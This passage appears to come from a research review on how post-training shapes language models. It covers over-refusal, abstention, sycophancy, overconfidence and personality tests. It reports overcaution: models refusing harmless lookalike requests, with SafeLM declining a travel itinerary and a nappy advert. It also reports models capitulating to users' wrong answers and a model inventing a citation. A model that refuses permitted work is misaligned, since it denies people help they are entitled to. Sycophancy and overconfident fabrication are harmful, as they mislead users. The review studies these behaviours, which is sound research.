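| Statement only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

Removing the statement cut over-refusal sharply, and a reason that named the act ("Counterfeiting money is illegal") worked better than one that didn't ("Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal"). Safety fell slightly. Mistral 7B complied with none of the MaliciousInstruct requests after training on the statement and reason, but with 6% after training on reasons alone and 8% when the reasons named the act. On four sets of harder attacks, training on reasons alone was about as safe as training on both parts. Average harmful compliance for Llama was 20% with reasons alone and 21% with both parts, and for Mistral it was 15% and 16%.

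When Kim and Kim moved the refusal statement from the beginning of the response to the end, the Llama model's compliance on XSTest lookalikes rose from 39% to 60%. When they instead replaced the refusal with "Thank you for asking!" before every reason, compliance was still only 44%, compared with 71% for the reasons alone. Using fifteen different refusal statements instead of repeating one raised compliance to 55%.

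A fixed opening therefore seems to be a large part of the problem. Because the opening is the same for every harmful request, the model can learn to produce it from a crude cue such as the word "shoot". The model has to use more of the request to predict a reason that names the act.

Kim and Kim tested this with "shoot" itself. Starting from the training set with reasons only, they added the refusal statement to the responses for the roughly 51 harmful requests containing that word. The resulting model answered 36 of 50 harmless questions about shooting, down from 44. Compliance on questions containing "kill", "drug" or "steal" hardly changed, which suggests that the model had learned to associate the statement with "shoot". But compliance on questions about money fell from 60% to 42% when they added the statement to the "shoot" responses, and by the same amount when they added it to the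 responses for any of the other three words, so some of the effect didn't depend on which word they chose.

### When the dataset includes the right answers

Developers can train a model to respond helpfully to lookalikes, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, but models still refuse some of them afterwards. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) attribute these remaining refusals to how training updates accumulate.

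In Llama 2 7B, Chen and colleagues found that training updates from harmful requests closely resembled one another, while updates from harmless requests varied much more. They attribute the similarity to the repetitive wording of refusals, which fits what Kim and Kim found about fixed openings. Similar updates add up to a larger change. A hundred updates of equal size in the same direction total 100 times one update, but if their directions are unrelated, they mostly cancel and total only about 10 times one update.

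The updates from harmful requests were also more similar to the update for refusing a lookalike than to the update for helping with it. Training on "How do I shoot someone?" would then push the photo question towards refusal, and many such examples could outweigh a few that correctly show the model helping with lookalikes. In Chen and colleagues' plots of the model's internal representations, harmful requests and lookalikes formed separate groups at layer 13 of 32 and overlapped more in deeper layers. The plots reduce the representations to a few dimensions, so they could hide differences that the model still uses.

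Their method, GOAL, first finds the 10 directions that account for most of the harmful updates. When the model trains on a lookalike, GOAL removes those directions from the update, and it leaves the harmful updates alone. It also adds a contrastive loss like the one in DCR. The training set had 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 lookalikes with helpful responses, and the comparison run used plain SFT on the same kinds of data:

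| Model | Training | Lookalikes answered, OR-Bench hard | Lookalikes answered, OKTest | Safety, JailbreakBench | Safety, four other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | None added | 62% | 64% | 90% | 97.5% |
| | SFT | 58% | 75% | 96% | 97.7% |
| | GOAL | 70% | 87% | 97% | 98.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | None added | 26% | 76% | 96% | 99.8% |
| | SFT | 66% | 92% | 96% | 97.9% |
| | GOAL | 77% | 97% | 96% | 98.6% |
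| Llama 2 13B | None added | 20% | 72% | 96% | 99.8% |
| | SFT | 59% | 94% | 97% | 99.8% |
| | GOAL | 73% | 97% | 97% | 99.8% |

All three models answered more lookalikes on both benchmarks after GOAL than after SFT, and were no less safe. But for the Llama models, most of the improvement came from plain SFT on a hundred correct answers to the right kind of question, much as in the toy model.

The theory behind GOAL is less convincing than its results. The method removes the part of an update that lies along a given direction, whether that part pushes towards refusal or away from it, so it could also discard some of the correction. Chen and colleagues prove that the remaining update still makes the helpful response more likely, but the full update would too. In their ablation, removing the directions without the contrastive loss raised compliance on the hard OR-Bench prompts from 66% to 72%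 for Llama 2 7B, and the full method reached 77%.

Chen and colleagues also retested DCR and got worse results than Lu and colleagues had reported. DCR beat plain SFT on only 7 of 15 over-refusal scores and had lower safety scores in all six comparisons. The retest used older models that had already been through post-training, whereas Lu and colleagues had started from base models. Contrastive training may work best before a model has learned to refuse.

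### Refusals learned before post-training

These experiments show that refusal training can cause over-refusal. A model can also encounter refusals earlier, in pretraining. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, made safety part of pretraining for SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite harmful passages to explain the dangers. They turned the most harmful passages, scoring 4 or 5, into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and gives a reason. SafeLM had trained on many refusals before its post-training began.

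In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the finished SafeLM on 300 ordinary requests. A language model judged 88.7% of SafeLM's replies helpful, compared with 93.7% for a same-sized model they had pretrained on conventionally filtered text. Both models refused nearly all direct harmful requests. SafeLM also declined to write a Japan travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare, calling the style inappropriate for the trip, and declined to write an advertisement for nappies.

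The gap is about 15 requests. Its cause is uncertain because SafeLM had trained on about six times as much text as the comparison model and had different post-training. Li and colleagues also pretrained a third model on text with a safety label after every passage. That model scored 96.0%, so adding safety material to pretraining doesn't always increase over-refusal.

Maini and colleagues got a different result in their own comparison, which held post-training more nearly constant. On 300 harmless prompts that look harmful, taken from the PHTest benchmark, they found no extra over-refusal after safety pretraining. Yet they acknowledge "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal" in their introduction. SafeLM shows that a model with refusals in its pretraining data can over-refuse, but the evidence that pretraining is the cause is weak.

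Base models offer a more direct test because they have had no official post-training. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) gave the OLMo 3 7B base model requests from XSTest and supplied the first words of its reply. When the reply began with "I'm sorry", the model went on to refuse both harmful requests and harmless ones, such as how to stop a Python process. Its internal activity also became more similar to its activity on refusals in the training data. OLMo 3's mid-training data included instruction-style text, so the model may have learned these refusals from written conversations with assistants.

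A refusal naturally follows an apology made in response to a request, so this result doesn't show that the base model would refuse if it generated its own opening. It does suggest one way post-training could increase refusals without teaching the model much new. Suppose a base model begins 1% of its replies with "I'm sorry" and refuses in 90% of those. Refusals with that opening then make up 0.9% of all replies. If post-training raises the share of replies with that opening to 50% and changes nothing else, such refusals make up 45% of all replies.

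Examples in the prompt can also make a base model over-refuse, without any change to its weights. Kim and Kim gave the Llama 3.1 8B base model a prompt with five sample exchanges, two of them about safety. When the refusals in those two exchanges included both a stock statement and a reason, the model complied with only 52% of the harmless XSTest prompts that resemble harmful ones. When the refusals gave only reasons, it complied with 81%, but its compliance with harmful requests also rose, from 4% to 6% on AdvBench and from 3% to 6% on MaliciousInstruct.

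Post-training is the best-supported cause of over-refusal, though not the only possible one. Researchers have repeatedly taken a model that seldom refused, trained it on refusals, and found that it then refused harmless requests too.

### Rewards and "I don't know"

Remedies for over-refusal don't necessarily affect abstention, where a model declines to answer because it doesn't know. None of these experiments measured abstention separately. One would expect reinforcement learning to reduce abstention because of the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues criticised, under which "I don't know" gets no points and a guess might get one.

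The tilting formula from RLHF gives a rough estimate of how strong the effect could be. Suppose a model abstains on half of its attempts at one kind of question, and its guesses are right 20% of the time. A guess earns 0.2 points on average and an abstention earns 0. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of guessing by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, so abstentions fall from 50% to 12%. If a wrong answer loses one point instead, a guess earns −0.6 points on average, and abstentions rise to more than 99%. With the same penalty, abstentions almost disappear on questions where guesses are right 80% of the time. Reinforcement learning can therefore encourage or discourage abstention, depending on the reward and on whether the model can tell questions it usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong.

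Actual training runs may differ from this ideal solution. Even a well-designed reward can rarely reinforce "I don't know" if the model almost never says it, and the same is true of confidence figures. SFT on examples of abstention, like those Meta used for Llama 3, could make the reply common enough to reinforce.

A controlled test would train the same checkpoint with each reward and compare abstentions on questions that the model can and can't answer. It would also need to count abstentions separately from refusals. Lu and colleagues' list of refusal phrases includes "I do not have access to" and "I am not sure that it's", either of which could begin an honest statement of ignorance. If reinforcement learning made such statements rarer, a researcher using that list could mistake fewer abstentions for less over-refusal.

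## What changes inside the model

Training a model on refusals makes it refuse more harmless requests, but its replies alone don't show why. The network may fail to distinguish "Where can I shoot a good photo?" from a question about shooting someone, or it may distinguish them and refuse anyway. Similarly, post-training could make a model overconfident by damaging its internal estimate of whether an answer is right, or by leaving the estimate intact but weakening its influence on the reply. To separate these possibilities, researchers examine activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes text.

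### Behaviours as directions

A language model processes text in several dozen layers. At each layer, it computes a list of typically thousands of numbers for every token. One can treat each list as the coordinates of a point. A direction is then a pattern of change in those coordinates, such as raising the first by two while lowering the second by one.

To find a direction for truth, researchers record a model's activations, which are lists of numbers, for many true and many false statements. They then subtract the average for the false statements from the average for the true ones. If each list had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones, the direction would be (2, −1). To score a new statement, they multiply each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction and add the results. The true average scores 5 and the false average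 scores 0, so a statement at (3, 2), which scores 4, would count as true.

The two groups should differ only in the property of interest. To find a direction for sycophancy, Yang and colleagues used 450 of the opinion questions from Perez and colleagues, with the two positions labelled A and B. They ran each question twice, once with the letter of the answer that agrees with the user and once with the other letter, and averaged the differences in activations at that letter. The agreeing answer was A in exactly half of the questions, because otherwise the direction might have represented the letter A instead of sycophancy.

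A direction that perfectly separates two groups may have no influence on behaviour. It may reflect something that accompanies the behaviour, or the model may compute it without using it for the reply. Researchers therefore test directions by steering, or adding the direction to the activations while the model writes. They check whether this changes the behaviour more than adding a random direction of the same size does. Successful steering shows that the direction can change the behaviour, but the behaviour may have a different cause when nobody intervenes. A stronger test is to remove the direction from the activations in cases where the behaviour occurs without steering, and see whether the behaviour stops.

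Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, using science questions that models answered correctly until the user named a wrong answer. In the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, the user's opinion began to affect the final position in the prompt around layer 12, but the model settled on an answer only from layer 17. A few attention heads, components that move information between tokens, carried the opinion to that position. Switching off a small set of them removed most of the agreement with wrong opinions and barely affected accuracy on questions without an opinion. In two other models, the signal was spread over more heads. When the user objected without naming an answer ("Are you sure?"), different heads were responsible, which supports Yao and colleagues' distinction between deference and capitulation.

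### Base and post-trained models compared

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, April 2025) compares the internals of base models with those of their SFT and finished versions, mainly in the Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B families.

The researchers first looked for where the models store facts. They gave a model a true statement ("The city of Paris is in France") and a false one ("The city of Seattle is in France"), and asked it to label each as true or false. They then reran the false statement with the activations from the true one copied in at a single layer and token. If the model's answer moved towards "TRUE", that location carried relevant knowledge. The resulting maps of these locations were nearly identical before and after post-training, with correlations of at least 0.98 between the base and finished Llama models on seven sets of statements. However, the researchers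 had set the weaker half of each map's range to zero, which hides small differences. Post-training had also apparently added new representations of the facts, because activations copied from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained one, but the reverse often failed.

The truthfulness direction also persisted through post-training. On six sets of statements, a classifier built from the base model's direction classified the finished Llama's activations about as accurately as one built from the finished model's own direction. Their accuracies differed by less than 4 percentage points. Steering with the base model's direction was also just as effective at changing the finished model's "TRUE" and "FALSE" answers. These statements were short and unambiguous, so the result may not extend to how a model represents whether its own long answer is right.

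The refusal direction that Du and colleagues found in the base Llama, by contrast, had very low similarity to those in its SFT and finished versions. When they added it to the finished model's activations, the model refused only 8% of harmless requests, compared with 100% when they added the finished model's own direction. They conclude that the base model's direction transfers poorly, but adding it to the SFT version made that model refuse 85%, so low similarity didn't always prevent an effect.

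Du and colleagues examined entropy neurons, which earlier work had identified as regulators of confidence. These neurons in the last layer make the next-token probabilities more or less spread out without changing their order. The researchers picked out ten in each model and found largely the same neurons, with similar properties, before and after post-training, so they conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the change in confidence. However, they compared the neurons' weights, not how strongly the neurons fire on real questions. An unchanged neuron could still contribute if changes in earlier layers made it fire more or less.

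*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identifies a different mechanism, a small group of components that raised the confidence figures models reported, whether or not their answers were correct. Adjusting only the ten most influential components greatly improved calibration. The study covered only post-trained models, so it does not show whether post-training created this mechanism, strengthened it or left it unchanged.

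### Old representations with new uses

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that a direction linked to refusal in post-trained models is already active in their base models. Du and colleagues found a different direction in the base model, but the two findings are compatible. The 2024 paper took its direction from the post-trained model and looked for it in the base model, whereas Du and colleagues derived theirs from the base model's own activations. A base model can contain the pattern that later controls refusal while another pattern has more effect on its own replies.

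Post-training can change a model's behaviour by strengthening the effect of a representation the base model already has, without changing the representation itself. Suppose a signal for harm has a value of 4 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones, both before and after post-training. The log-odds of refusing are −5 plus the signal times a weight. In the base model the weight is 0.5, so the model refuses about 5% of harmful requests. If post-training raises the weight to 2.5, it refuses about 99% of them. In both cases, it refuses about 0.7% of harmless requests.

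*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested whether post-training works this way, using six base models and their post-trained versions. In one task, the models judged whether statements, some of them negated, were true. Simple classifiers could read the truth from every model's activations almost perfectly, but several base models' answers didn't reflect it. Post-training corrected those answers.

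Post-training made the models worse at another task, in which Laubrock asked them whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Classifiers again separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and they often ranked the texts in the wrong order. On average, post-training lowered the answers' sensitivity (d′, which is 0 at chance and negative when judgments are reversed) by 0.34. In the two model families with a checkpoint for every stage, the change happened during SFT.

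Laubrock then swapped activations between checkpoints. From the middle layers onward, swapping the activations for the question that followed the text transferred the change, while swapping those for the text itself did not. In earlier layers, the text's representation sometimes mattered too. For negated statements, it contributed in all four models that Laubrock traced, strongly in one. Post-training therefore mostly changed how the models used their representations of the text.

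A training experiment supports this more directly. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became inverted on chat messages, while the classifiers' outputs changed little. Even correct labels can teach a model to use a signal in a way that fails on other kinds of text.

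### The "can't answer" pathway

A model that abstains well needs some internal signal of what it knows. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced part of the mechanism for this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They approximated its computations with a more interpretable network of 30 million features, many of which respond to a single recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they mapped which features promoted or suppressed others, then tested the result by changing activations in the original model.

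When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologised and said it had no definitive record of such a person. A group of "can't answer" features promoted the apology. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and an assistant activated this group, so it appears to be on by default. Features for unfamiliar names activated it further. When asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan, Claude answered "Basketball", because features for known people and known answers suppressed the group.

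Interventions mostly confirmed this account. When the researchers activated the known-answer features for Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, Claude sometimes gave an evasive reply such as "Underspecified".

The pathway can also fail when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the answer. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, Claude gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study, it said that it couldn't confidently name one. In the Karpathy case, some of the known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and this was enough to turn off the default of declining. Suppressing those features strongly enough made Claude decline.

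On this account, abstention and overconfidence have a common cause. The pathway influences whether the model answers, and if familiarity wrongly suppresses it, the model states its most plausible guess as confidently as a fact. A single invented citation doesn't establish overconfidence. If the account is right, though, confidence should exceed accuracy most on obscure questions about well-known people and subjects, because the name can be familiar even when the model hasn't learned the answer.

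Anthropic's plain-language summary describes declining as Claude's default behaviour, but the evidence is narrower. The researchers obtained satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published those cases. Their interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Claude decline to answer about Jordan. They write that they have probably captured only part of the mechanism.

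The study also can't show what post-training added, because it had no base model for comparison. Without the conversation format, Claude completed the sentence about Batkin with "Pickleball", but that was the same post-trained model with a different prompt. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) provides more direct evidence. It used a tool trained only on a base model's activations to find directions that indicate whether the model knows a person, film or other subject. The same directions affected whether the post-trained version declined to answer. The ability to recognize familiar names seems to come from pretraining, and post-training appears to teach the model to use it when deciding whether to answer.

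Models also represent abstention and refusal in partly similar ways. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 matched sets of four questions: one that calls for abstention, one that calls for refusal, and an answerable version of each. In six post-trained models, the internal directions for abstention and refusal had a peak similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means identical. A classifier trained to detect refusals also detected abstentions with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on abstentions detected refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy.

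Some of the overlap between refusal and abstention may arise because both kinds of reply begin with an apology. The overlap is still a reason to measure abstention when training a model to refuse less, since changing one could affect the other.

### Character directions and the training data

If post-training mostly puts existing representations to new uses, directions for traits such as sycophancy should appear before post-training begins. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for directions for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. They had each checkpoint continue descriptions of a character with the trait and of one with the opposite trait, kept the continuations that fitted the character, and took the difference between the average activations for the two sets.

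Yang and colleagues cite this work as showing that such directions are largely formed by early mid-training. The paper itself reports the first usable ones much earlier, within the first 0.22% of pretraining, although the direction for humour had barely emerged by the end. The early directions had a similarity of only about 0.3 to their final form and kept changing throughout pretraining, but they could still steer the finished assistant.

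Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training adjusts how strongly traits are expressed rather than creating them. Steering towards evil and sycophancy had less effect after DPO, which they interpret as suppression. This doesn't show that DPO made OLMo 3 less sycophantic in use, because resistance to steering is a different measure from resistance to a user. Blank and colleagues found that OLMo 3 gave in to users' objections more often after DPO.

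Yang and colleagues used their sycophancy direction to look for the source of the behaviour in the training data. They ran examples from each dataset through the finished model, averaged the activations over each response, subtracted the average for all the training data, and scored the result along the direction. A positive score means that a text activates the direction more than the average training text does. The scores below can't be compared between models:

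| Model | SFT responses | Preferred responses | Preferred minus rejected | SFT examples seen per preference pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 43 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.052 | 0.066 | 0.020 | 17 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.021 | 7 |

SFT and preference data had similar average scores in two of the three families. But the models were trained on many more SFT examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every family were SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues infer that most exposure to sycophancy happens during SFT, though they acknowledge that the scores are "not in and of themselves causally definitive".

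The scores may not measure sycophancy. The top dataset for OLMo 3 consists of maths word problems, such as one about a farmer called Mr. Johnson who weighs his cows. High-scoring texts tend to contain named people and cheerful words, which may resemble the personal introductions that the researchers used to find the direction. For Tülu 3, the dataset rankings from the base and finished models differed greatly, with a correlation of only 0.18.

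Steering also gave mixed support. On a scale from 0 to 100, it raised sycophancy from 23 to 50 in SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 in Tülu 3. In OLMo 3, it raised sycophancy only from 27 to 28, or to 35 with steering at a different layer. On two-option questions, strong steering made models favour the word "Agree" even when siding with the user meant choosing "Disagree".

Multiplying average scores by the number of examples also suits SFT better than DPO, which depends on the difference between preferred and rejected responses. Tülu 3's preferred responses scored almost exactly average, but they outscored the rejected ones by about as much as in the other families. A preference dataset can therefore push a model along the direction without looking sycophantic on average, much as the Qwen3 pairs did in Blank and colleagues' experiments. RLVR has no scores because developers release its prompts but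 not the responses, yet OLMo 3's largest rise in agreement with users' opinions came during that stage.

The scores are most useful for choosing which datasets to test. To find out whether the high-scoring datasets cause sycophancy, someone would have to repeat SFT without them and measure how sycophantic the resulting model is.

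## Psychological tests of base and post-trained models

Psychologists use experiments and questionnaires to study many tendencies besides confidence, such as how people weigh risks or judge arguments. Most of these tests are text, so researchers can give them to a language model before and after post-training. The results are evidence about how widely post-training changes behaviour and whether a word like "overconfident" means the same for a model as for a person.

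### Predicting what people do

For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), Binz, Akata and colleagues assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of behavioural experiments. It holds 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session, including the instructions. In one experiment, the participant sees strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and presses one key for real English words and another for invented ones.

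The researchers scored a model by the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to each of the participants' responses. This is the pretraining loss applied only to those responses. A lower score means a better prediction.

In the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 3 families, the base model beat its post-trained version in almost every comparison, but the gaps were very small. Binz and colleagues report them as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the data. The average gap was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models that also process images. Psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect.

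The gap has grown with each Qwen generation. For instruction-following models, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people. Something in Qwen's newer post-training presumably widened the gap, but the comparison doesn't show which stage was responsible.

One plausible cause is the sharpening that also raises confidence. Suppose 70% of people choose option A, and a base model gives A a probability of 70%, for an average loss of 0.61. If post-training raises that probability to 95%, the loss rises to 0.93, because the model now gives only 5% to the choice that 30% of people make. A is still the model's most probable answer, so its top guess is still right 70% of the time.

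Binz and colleagues tested whether post-training only makes models less random by comparing the models' most likely responses with people's. If that were the only change, these responses would match people's at least as often after post-training as before. In some models they matched less often, so post-training must also have changed which response was most likely. The test doesn't show how much of the gap between base and post-trained models comes from reduced randomness.

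The gap between base and post-trained models was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Base models have a natural advantage in the language experiments because they are trained to predict human writing. In the reasoning experiments, people make mistakes that a model learns to avoid when its training rewards correct answers, so a post-trained model can be less human-like because it is right more often.

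Further training can also improve the match. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on the experiments in Psych-201's smaller predecessor, predicted people better than it had before fine-tuning on tasks absent from its training data, with an average *d* of 0.28 (standard error 0.10). That is twice the size of the loss in reasoning models. However, Centaur was trained on human choices rather than to make it a better assistant, which shows that the training target matters.

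Telling base or post-trained models about the participant hardly helped. Binz and colleagues put an interview with details such as age, nationality and education before the transcript, and the effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.02.

### Biases that tuning brings out

A cognitive bias is a regular departure from logical or consistent choice. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) made an early case that post-training creates or strengthens such biases. They adapted classic experiments, including one on the certainty effect, people's tendency to overvalue a sure thing. In the control version, the model chooses between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. In the treatment version, it chooses between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. The $4,000 gamble is worth more on average in both versions, but many people switch to the $3,000 once it is certain.

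The bias score is the share of treatment questions on which the model picks the option the bias favours, minus the share of control questions on which it does so. A model that picks the $3,000 option in 90% of treatment questions and 70% of control questions scores 0.20.

The study also tested belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The score is how much more accurate answers are when the conclusion's real-world plausibility points to the right verdict than when the argument is about invented things such as "zint" and "thade".

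| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, base | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5, davinci-002 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5, davinci-003 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5, base | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B, post-trained | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

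Every post-trained model in the table scores higher than its base model. Results were mixed for a third bias, the decoy effect, which is the tendency to prefer an option once a clearly worse version of it is added. Flan-T5 showed the effect for cheaper products but the reverse for expensive ones.

The base models may have scored near zero because they couldn't do the tasks rather than because they were more rational. A model that calls every argument valid, or picks between gambles at random, scores zero because it responds in the same way to both versions. The researchers also measured the two kinds of model differently, comparing the likelihoods of set answers for base models but using the text that post-trained models generated. And a model that simply handles familiar words better than invented ones would get a positive score for belief bias.

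Other results suggest the opposite. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites earlier work in which the intuitive biases of older GPT models were weaker or absent in ChatGPT. It also cites a comparison in which two reasoning models resisted the framing effect better than other models did (for example, they were less swayed by whether a treatment was described as having "90% survival" or "10% mortality") but did no better on other biases.

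### Swapping the instruction data

Three of the same researchers, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), followed up with a controlled experiment in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They trained two base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, on each of the two instruction datasets that the models' developers had used for SFT, a method they call cross-tuning. They ran every combination with three random seeds, which fix chance features of a run such as the order of the examples. They then scored each of the 12 resulting models between −1 and 1 on 32 biases.

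Models with the same base model had more similar bias scores than models trained on the same instructions, which suggests that the biases come more from pretraining than from the instructions. On a scale where 1 means cleanly separated groups and 0 means no grouping, sorting the models by base model scored 0.104, sorting by instruction data scored 0.028, and random sorting scored 0.014. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other people had fine-tuned.

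The paper's conclusion that models "overwhelmingly retain" their pretraining biases is too strong for a score of 0.104. In the same analysis, the average distance between two models' lists of scores was 1.18 when they shared a base model and 1.33 when they didn't, a difference of about 11%. When models were grouped by instruction data instead, the difference was about 4%. Pretraining mattered more than the choice of instructions, but most of the variation between models was not associated with either.

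Some of this was due to chance. The score for a single bias was sometimes near zero with one random seed and much higher with another. Even when averaged over three seeds, the scores had correlations of only 0.49 (OLMo) and 0.59 (T5) with those of the developers' own fine-tuned models.

Another limit of the design is that OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining text, so an effect attributed to "pretraining" could come from any of these differences. To save computation, the researchers used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights and may leave more of the base model's behaviour in place than full training would. The fully trained Llama 2 and Mistral versions make this less of a concern. None of the experiments isolated preference optimisation or RLVR, so they can't establish how those stages affect biases.

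Most importantly, the comparison doesn't test whether SFT changes biases, and SFT clearly does change them. OLMo's score for belief bias on invalid arguments rose from 0.00 to 0.53 with its developers' SFT, while its score on valid ones fell from 0.04 to −0.32. Both scores rose for T5. The 2023 and 2025 papers are therefore compatible, because SFT can bring out a bias that the base model didn't show, and the base model can still influence which biases appear and in which direction.

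A stronger human-like bias is also consistent with Psych-201. If 80% of people take the certain $3,000 and a post-trained model takes it every time, the model shows a stronger certainty effect than people do. It also predicts their choices badly, because it gives almost no probability to the option that the other 20% choose.

### Personality questionnaires

Questionnaires are easier to run than experiments, since the model only has to rate statements about itself. The best known measure the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave six base models and their post-trained versions a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation. Each model answered every item 27 times under different prompts and levels of randomness.

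Post-trained models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic than base models did. An increase of one standard deviation in openness multiplied the odds that a set of answers came from a post-trained model by about 4.4. Extraversion and conscientiousness didn't change significantly. The post-trained models' answers also varied less on five of the six traits. The paper's text puts this reduction at 40% to 45%, but a figure caption gives 60% to 66%.

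Post-training clearly changed the answers, but the base models may not have had a personality for it to change. If a model picks ratings almost at random on a five-point scale, its ratings will average about 3 and vary a lot. Once it learns to answer such questions consistently, the average can shift and the ratings can vary less, even if nothing else about its behaviour has changed. The same problem arose with the base models' stated confidence.

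Han and colleagues then tested whether the answers predicted behaviour in tasks on risk-taking, stereotyping, sycophancy and confidence in factual answers. Across 12 post-trained models, only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the same direction as in people, close to the 50% expected by chance. Qwen3 235B was the exception, matching the human direction in 82% of cases. Prompting a model to play an agreeable character greatly raised its self-reported agreeableness but barely changed its sycophancy.

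Big Five traits only weakly predict specific acts in people too. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, much of the same team (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore asked 11 models about the exact behaviour they would then test, such as whether the models intended to flip cards carefully in a gambling game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers and behaviour correlated at 0.67 for the confidence task, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for the card game. Big Five scores correlated with behaviour at no more than 0.07 on any of these tasks.

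But in a shared conversation the earlier answers are part of the prompt, and the model may simply continue their pattern. When the researchers used separate conversations, the link for sycophancy largely disappeared. The links for the confidence task and implicit bias remained, although the one for implicit bias was reversed. In the shared conversations, a stronger stated intention to avoid stereotypes went with more stereotyped responses.

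Questionnaires designed for humans may measure the wrong things in language models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about habits on which models are known to differ, including over-refusal, hedging and sycophancy. The 25 models' answers fell into five consistent groups, which Contreras treated as traits. People then rated the same traits in a sample of the models' responses to ordinary requests, and three language models rated all 2,500 responses.

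| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Human ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses ambiguous requests) | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original, confident, opinionated) | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |

The most informative trait is guardedness. People and model judges largely agreed on which models were guarded, but the models' own answers did not predict those judgments. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it nearly two standard deviations above average. With only 25 models, the individual correlations are imprecise, and the one for boldness could plausibly be anywhere from −0.33 to 0.47. The average of the five correlations, 0.09, is more certain, with an upper limit of 0.18.

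*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also found, for 25 models and four traits, that self-reports often did not rank models in the same order as their behaviour did. One reason may be that models describe a typical assistant rather than themselves. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a model's answers about itself correlated about as well with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27). The average of other models' predictions about themselves also predicted a model's behaviour better than its own prediction did (0.35 against 0.24).

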